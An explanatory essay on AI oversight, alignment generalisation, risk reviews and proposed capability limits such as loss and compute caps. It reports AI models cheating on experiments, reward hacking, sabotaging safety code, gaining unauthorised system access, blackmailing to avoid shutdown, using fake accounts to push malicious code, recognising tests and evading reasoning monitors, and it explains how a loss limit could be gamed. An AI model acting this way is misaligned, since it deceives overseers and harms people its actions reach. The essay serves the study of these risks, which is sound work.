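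Anthropic then asked AI to work on the problem. In April 2026 the company reported that two of its researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in a week of work on weak-to-strong training with small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work. The copies' best method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. Some copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer was usually right and skipped the weak supervisor, which defeated the purpose of the experiment. People caught this, but such cheating would be harder to catch in research they didn't understand.

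Another proposal is a chain of supervisors, each slightly more capable than the last. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models of different strengths performed in games where one tries to expose the other's mistakes or deception, and used the results to estimate the best possible chain. They estimated that if the final system were 400 Elo points stronger than the first supervisor, oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debates but 10% of the time when the stronger model had hidden a flaw in a program. The rates fell as the gap grew. These are simple games, so the trend is more informative than the exact percentages.

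The volume of AI output also makes human review difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. To look for others, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Reading those at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. The review found no other cases as serious, but its reliability depends on how well Claude judges transcripts of other Claude models.

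### Whether good behaviour carries over

If people can't check superhuman work, they have to train models on cases they can judge and hope the good behaviour carries over to the rest. Whether it does is another question about generality, though it concerns a system's values more than its skills.

Training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

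A control experiment suggests why. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code had almost no such effect. Without that context, the model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive its users, and not just how to write bad code. OpenAI researchers found in June 2025 that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to reverse the effect in a model.

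Companies sometimes reward cheating by accident when they train models. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks that the company had used in real training. The model then began to misbehave in other situations too, and tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of tests. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those programming tasks prevented most of the misbehavior outside them.

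*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how far good behaviour spreads. It tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table gives the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved.

| Training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 22% |
| Examples of AIs resisting similar temptations | 15% |
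| Similar examples that also explain the AI's ethical reasons | 3% |
| About three times as many of these | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging because the AI in those examples only gives advice and never faces a temptation itself. This training also used only about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the row above, and led to better results on a separate, broader test of misbehaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories were related to blackmail.

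Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that what a model learns from examples also depends on what it has read about its intended values. Two models given the same later training could adopt different values if they had first read different documents. Developers can use this, but it also means a model can behave well in every training example for reasons its developers didn't intend.

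Evidence from later in 2026 is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already found an example in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than later models did.

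Anthropic has used the better methods in every model it has released since Opus 4.5, but one of the four unauthorised break-ins involved an early version of the next model, Opus 4.6. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, which makes the break-ins weaker evidence of bad values. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them only partly to the set-up. It also identifies motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

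All of these tests use situations that people can judge. No experiment can yet show directly whether good behaviour would carry over to work that people don't understand.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

There are three main reasons an AI system might not cause a catastrophe: it can't, it doesn't try, or something stops it. An outside review of Anthropic's safety case found that the case relied mostly on the first.

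Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as of July 2026 was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this conclusion for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.)

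If AI abilities had a ceiling near human level, limited capabilities might keep the risk low indefinitely. Without one, this protection is temporary. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe if it tried, a 1% chance that it would try, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. If these are independent, the overall risk is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.00005$$

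or 1 in 20,000. If the model becomes capable enough that it certainly could cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 1 in 200, even if its motives and the safeguards stay the same. The safeguards would probably get worse, because a more capable model is better at evading them. To return to the original risk, developers would have to make bad motives or failed safeguards 100 times less likely. (All these probabilities are invented.)

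It's also getting harder to show that capabilities are limited. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

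Evidence about AI systems' motives can't yet replace evidence about their capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it's hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests. Reading a model's written reasoning used to help, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text could provide the missing evidence, though Anthropic doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

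*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from the lack of a ceiling. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. This argument also requires the superintelligence to pursue goals, and those goals to be the wrong ones. LeCun rejects the idea that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, but the argument doesn't depend on that idea, because having more resources and not being switched off could help a system achieve almost any goal.

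The experiments with Claude suggest that training can influence what a model tries to do, so the wrong goals aren't inevitable. They don't show that this influence is reliable enough for a system nobody can correct. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub similarly judges most current models to be pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

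### Why breadth adds to the danger

Serious crimes usually take several kinds of skill, and someone who lacks one of them needs an accomplice. Suppose a plot needs five specialists, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all five agree is 1 in 32. An AI system with all five skills would replace these five possible refusals with one, or with none if it always obeys.

A general AI system can combine skills, so giving it a narrow task doesn't limit it to narrow methods. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its usual safeguards against hacking. A program that could only find security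 flaws would have had to stop once it needed a person's approval, but Mythos 5 could also write to the developer.

Breadth can also make tests less reliable. Unlike a protein model, a language model is trained on text that discusses AI safety tests, so it may recognise when it is being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may have been able to tell they were being tested.

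Breadth also has advantages. A system with broad knowledge of people's lives is less likely to treat "get me to the airport as fast as possible" as permission to run over pedestrians. A narrow route planner can only account for what its designers included.

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could have the benefits of superintelligence without building a single superintelligent agent. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, consists of many systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. For a bridge, one service might propose designs, another calculate the loads and a third look for faults, while people choose among the designs. Each service could be far above human level, but none would have a goal that extended beyond its own task.

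The services would be comprehensive because one of them would develop new services. Together they could do almost anything a general system could, including automating AI research, so recursive improvement wouldn't require a machine that rewrites itself. Drexler also thought that people could use several independently developed systems to check one another, because it would be hard for systems with different training and no shared memory to cooperate in a deception.

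One objection to Drexler is that general systems are cheaper than specialized ones when the tasks have a lot in common. The leading companies now sell general models that can do thousands of tasks, which is evidence against Drexler on this point.

Drexler replies in his 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model* that broad knowledge doesn't require a single broad agent. A company can train one general model and use separate copies of it to propose plans, criticise them and carry out the parts that people approve. This keeps most of the savings but is less safe than using unrelated systems, because copies of one model tend to share blind spots and could cooperate more easily.

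Someone could also combine the services into an agent. This only requires a program that repeatedly gets the next step from a planning service and sends it to a service that can carry it out. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people would have strong reasons to do this, because agents get more done than tools and can learn better by choosing their own experiments. If an AI step takes five seconds and a person takes five minutes to approve it, requiring approval makes each step take 61 times as long. A company whose rivals skip the approval will be tempted to skip it too.

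Drexler's supporters can answer that a chain of separate services is still easier to inspect than one large network, because people can read what passes between the services and replace any they don't trust. People can also approve the few steps that can't be undone and let the rest run without approval. This is a good argument for building systems this way, but people could still build them differently.

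It may also be possible to make a general model narrower when necessary. In 2026, Anthropic published a method called modular pretraining, which confines knowledge with dangerous uses to specific parts of a language model that developers can switch on or off. A virologist with permission could use the full model, while everyone else would get a version with less knowledge of virology. This would limit misuse of the switched-off knowledge, but it wouldn't help much if a model caused harm through ordinary planning and persuasion.

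### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different way to separate intelligence from agency in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025). Their "Scientist AI" would be general and possibly superhuman, but it would only explain and predict. One part would generate theories about the world from data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. It would have no goals of its own, and its training wouldn't reward it for changing anything.

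An ordinary language model learns to write what people would write, including their lies and mistakes. The Scientist AI would instead treat each statement as evidence. If a thousand web pages promoted a useless medicine, it might conclude that someone was paying for advertisements.

It would also keep several theories in mind and weigh them by their probability. This matters if people use it as a guardrail that decides whether another AI's proposed action is safe. Suppose one theory is 98% likely to be true and gives the action a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. A rival theory is 2% likely to be true and gives it a 50% chance. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would report a risk of 0.1%, but the average over both theories is

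$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.02 \times 50\% \approx 1.1\%$$

A guardrail that blocks anything above 0.5% would stop the action. Bengio and colleagues suggest the system could also help scientists with their research, and eventually help them work out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible.

The objection about combining services also applies here. Anyone who can ask "which action would be most likely to achieve this goal?" and then take that action has an agent. The guardrail could block dangerous questions, but only if users can't remove it. For the reasons Branwen gave, rivals might also reject a system that only answers questions.

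The Scientist AI might avoid much of this problem if it served as a guardrail, because a company could keep its profitable agents and use it to check them. It would still have to be good enough to foresee the harm. It could not consider every possible theory, for the same reason that nobody can run AIXI, so a real version would use approximations and might miss the one theory that predicts a disaster. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea.

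### Dangerous specialists

Avoiding general agents wouldn't remove the risk from narrow tools. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed their drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The program had no goals beyond its search and couldn't make the molecules, but someone with a chemistry laboratory might have been able to use its results.

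Biological tools have since improved. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used AI models trained on DNA to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses can't infect people, and the models' developers had kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the original training data. But the experiment showed that a narrow model can help design a working virus, which no person could do just by looking at DNA sequences.

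Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported using AI design tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of toxins and other hazardous proteins. The screening software missed many of them because they no longer closely resembled the originals. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it isn't known how many would have been harmful.

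The safeguards for such tools don't depend on the tool's motives. Laboratories can screen orders, and developers can restrict access or leave dangerous data out of training. But only 3% of the 375 biological AI models that Epoch AI surveyed in early 2025 had any safeguards.

An attacker with a biological design tool would still have a lot to do, such as choosing a design, getting the materials and working out why an experiment failed. General models could help with these steps. In a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biological work, and has blocked potential attempts to misuse them for bioweapons. A general agent could also operate the design tool for the user, giving someone with little training both broad help and superhuman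 design ability.

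## Proposed limits based on human level or generality

Several laws and proposals now set limits on AI based on human level, generality or both. A ban on AI that far exceeds people would be pointless if human level were a ceiling, and regulators can't apply a law for general systems without some way to recognise one. The laws and proposals differ mainly in what regulators would measure, and each would miss some systems that could do serious harm.

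### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

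The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Read literally, this would exclude a system that outperformed everyone at hacking, persuasion and AI research but was mediocre at writing novels. Developers also tend to find out what a model can do only after training it, so they might break a ban on developing superintelligence before they knew they had.

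These would be weaknesses in a law, but the statement is a declaration of principle, and people can agree that there should be a limit before they agree on what it should be.

### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, had already proposed more precise limits in *Keep the Future Human*. They would get stricter with each of three properties in which a system is strong: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold would face few restrictions because it is strong only in intelligence, while a system strong in all three would need government approval before it could be trained.

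Autonomy is the easiest of the three to add later, because a short program can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent. The same is true of Drexler's bounded services. A regulator would therefore have to control what users do with a model as well as what its developer sells.

Aguirre also proposes caps on computing power, which is easier to check than autonomy or generality. The caps would bar anyone from using more than 10²⁷ operations to train a system, or more than 10²⁰ operations a second to run one. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second is probably enough to match a human brain. If so, a system at the second cap would have the computing power of 100,000 brains.

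Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed cap on training compute. If they become three times as efficient each year, then after five years a training run at the cap would achieve as much as one with 243 times the compute would have at the start. To keep the cap equally strict, regulators would have to lower it by two thirds every year.

### The EU's general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models, meaning any model that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this definition is hard to apply, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rough test of whether a model took more than 10²³ operations to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A chess model wouldn't qualify even if it took ten times as many operations to train.

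Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities. The Act defines these models by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations qualifies. The definition doesn't refer to human level, and the standard would rise if every leading model became far more capable than people.

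The AI models that helped to design working viruses in 2025 would probably fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models, because they generate DNA sequences rather than language. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers some narrow systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it doesn't include genome design. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. This could exempt a company's strongest internal model, even if it does much of the company's AI research.

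California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, but capable models increasingly need less than that. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models below that threshold, and many far below it, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these were the most capable models available when they came out. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, but that threshold will also become outdated if algorithms keep improving.

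### OpenAI's case for a limit based on loss

By autumn 2026, people in the industry were discussing limits on AI capability. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that several speakers at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, said it may be necessary to limit how intelligent future systems become, but offered few details on how to do it.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a way to measure such a limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mostly from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. (Prediction helps with compression because likely tokens can have short codes. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and one with a probability of 1/4 takes two.) Pachocki thinks other methods mostly harness abilities that come from pretraining, and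 therefore wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss. Unlike a count of operations, loss also reflects improvements in algorithms.

Pachocki reports loss under the name log-perplexity, since perplexity is e raised to the loss. GPT-4's loss is about 0.91, so its perplexity is

$$e^{0.91} \approx 2.48$$

Its average uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. The table converts the other figures the same way.

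| Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps |
| below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

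Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. One example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The proposal, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, doesn't specify the first limit.

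The next set of abilities may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI already had an internal model with a loss of 0.732 in November. At the faster rate, its successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the slower rate, they would take almost a year and a half to reach 0.70.

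The acceleration may partly reflect the choice of test. OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of code from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models get more training on code. That would make them look better on this test than on ordinary writing. But the choice of test seems to matter little, at least in open models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the three sets of results correlated strongly.

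A given fall in loss is also hard to interpret. Text is never completely predictable, so loss has a minimum above zero, and nobody knows what it is. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges this and thinks small improvements near the minimum could bring large gains in intelligence. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.60, but 64% if it is 0.65.

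### A limit relative to people

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. The commentator Downes (2026) quotes their two principles in a piece of the same title. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

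The proposal goes further than the two men's earlier position. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that in 2023 they and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for strict standards for the most powerful systems and warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar". They now say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

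In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that the new essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. The limits could also loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Downes calls the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems a little harsh, since requiring developers to demonstrate safeguards would restrict them if someone enforced it, though the proposal doesn't yet restrict anyone because it has no number or enforcer.

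Unlike an IQ score, perplexity doesn't show where a model ranks among people, although Altman and Brockman call it the "closest approximation of model IQ" that they have. Ranking people and models by perplexity would put people very low. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than fairly small language models of the time, although those models were far worse than people at most other work. A regulator therefore can't use a loss of 0.70 to judge how far a model is above human level at anything except predicting text.

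"Relative to people" also doesn't specify which people. A limit slightly above the best individual would be much stricter than one slightly above a large company. If human abilities include what people can do with AI, each improvement in AI would raise the human standard, and the limit could loosen without any improvement in safety.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

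Most seriously, pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually shows the least a model can do, but not the most. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a high loss may still be capable.

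This objection is decisive against a limit based only on loss, but less damaging to Pachocki's proposal, which includes other, unspecified measurements.

Kaplan also argues that companies could game the measure. They could change the final stage of pretraining, or train with a different objective, in ways that raised the loss but did little harm to the finished product. In the simplest case, a developer could make a model put 5% of its probability on a meaningless token every time. The probability of each real token would fall to 95% of what it was, which would raise the loss by

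$$-\ln(0.95) \approx 0.05$$

A model with a loss of 0.69 would then appear to have a loss of 0.74, outside the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. The developer could block the meaningless token whenever customers used the model, so they would never notice. An inspector with access to the model would catch this crude trick, but might miss subtler ones. Making a model look worse on a capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores.

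Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to use smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one can teach a model to chase scores. 机器之心 reports results from automated tests for misaligned behaviour in four recent Claude models, where lower scores are better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and scores improved with size to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But four models are a small sample, and Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test.

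Better pretraining could also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less reasoning for monitors to check. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to improve the monitors too. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, so it's unclear whether limiting pretraining would make AI safer or more dangerous at a given level of ability.

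### Different tokens at different companies

Loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose OpenAI's model divides a 1,000-word passage into 1,300 tokens and has an average loss of 0.76, a total of 988. If Anthropic's model divides the same passage into 1,700 tokens and has the same total loss, its average is 0.58. Anthropic's model appears to be far ahead, even though the two predict the passage equally well.

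Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so a simple limit on loss per token would restrict Anthropic first. Several OpenAI researchers replied that they hadn't proposed a specific rule and that this would be easy to correct. They are right that the arithmetic is easy to correct, since regulators could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. But both companies would have to use the same test passages. Companies could train on the passages if they were public, and keeping them secret would require someone to hold them and run the tests.

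Tokens can complicate comparisons even within one company. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new way of dividing text into tokens introduced with GPT-4o. The new method uses fewer tokens for the same text, which would raise the loss per token and hide some of the improvement since GPT-4.

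### What one number can do

A single score can usefully summarize a model's abilities because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. But researchers have observed this pattern only while companies were trying to improve their models in the ordinary way. Once companies face consequences for exceeding a certain score, they have a reason to improve all the abilities it doesn't measure.

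Ivanov's study gives a rough idea of how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Ivanov examined 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If this held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve their rate of progress, so a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to them, and they might move faster if a cap led them to spend more on reinforcement learning. Still, halving the rate of progress could help a lot if people used the time to improve safeguards.

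A capability index would reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, but the full score is available only once the model exists, whereas loss gives a warning before reinforcement learning begins. A model can also be dangerously strong in one subject without having a high average, and a tool for designing viruses would score close to zero. Outsiders would struggle to check Anthropic's version, which includes internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

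Kaplan therefore wants to keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside each company would check the results. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly thinks that AI's share of research and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Both are more closely related to what people fear than intelligence is; for example, a model that can't escape its monitors is less dangerous than an equally intelligent one that can.

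Using more measurements also gives people more to argue about. If loss and the index are below their limits but a model sometimes evades its monitors, a company will want to know what rate of evasion is too high. Developers would have to agree on such thresholds in advance, because a company that has just spent billions on a model has a strong reason to interpret an unclear result in its favour.

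Even a perfect measure of each model wouldn't stop companies from learning how to build better ones. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that they would keep discovering better algorithms while they stayed below the limit. AI could then improve very suddenly when the limit rose, or when someone stole the algorithms and ignored the limit. Stein-Perlman would prefer to limit computing power, or to make companies wait before they use a new model. Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Such a delay would give evaluators time to study the model, and it wouldn't require an exact measure of the model's intelligence first.
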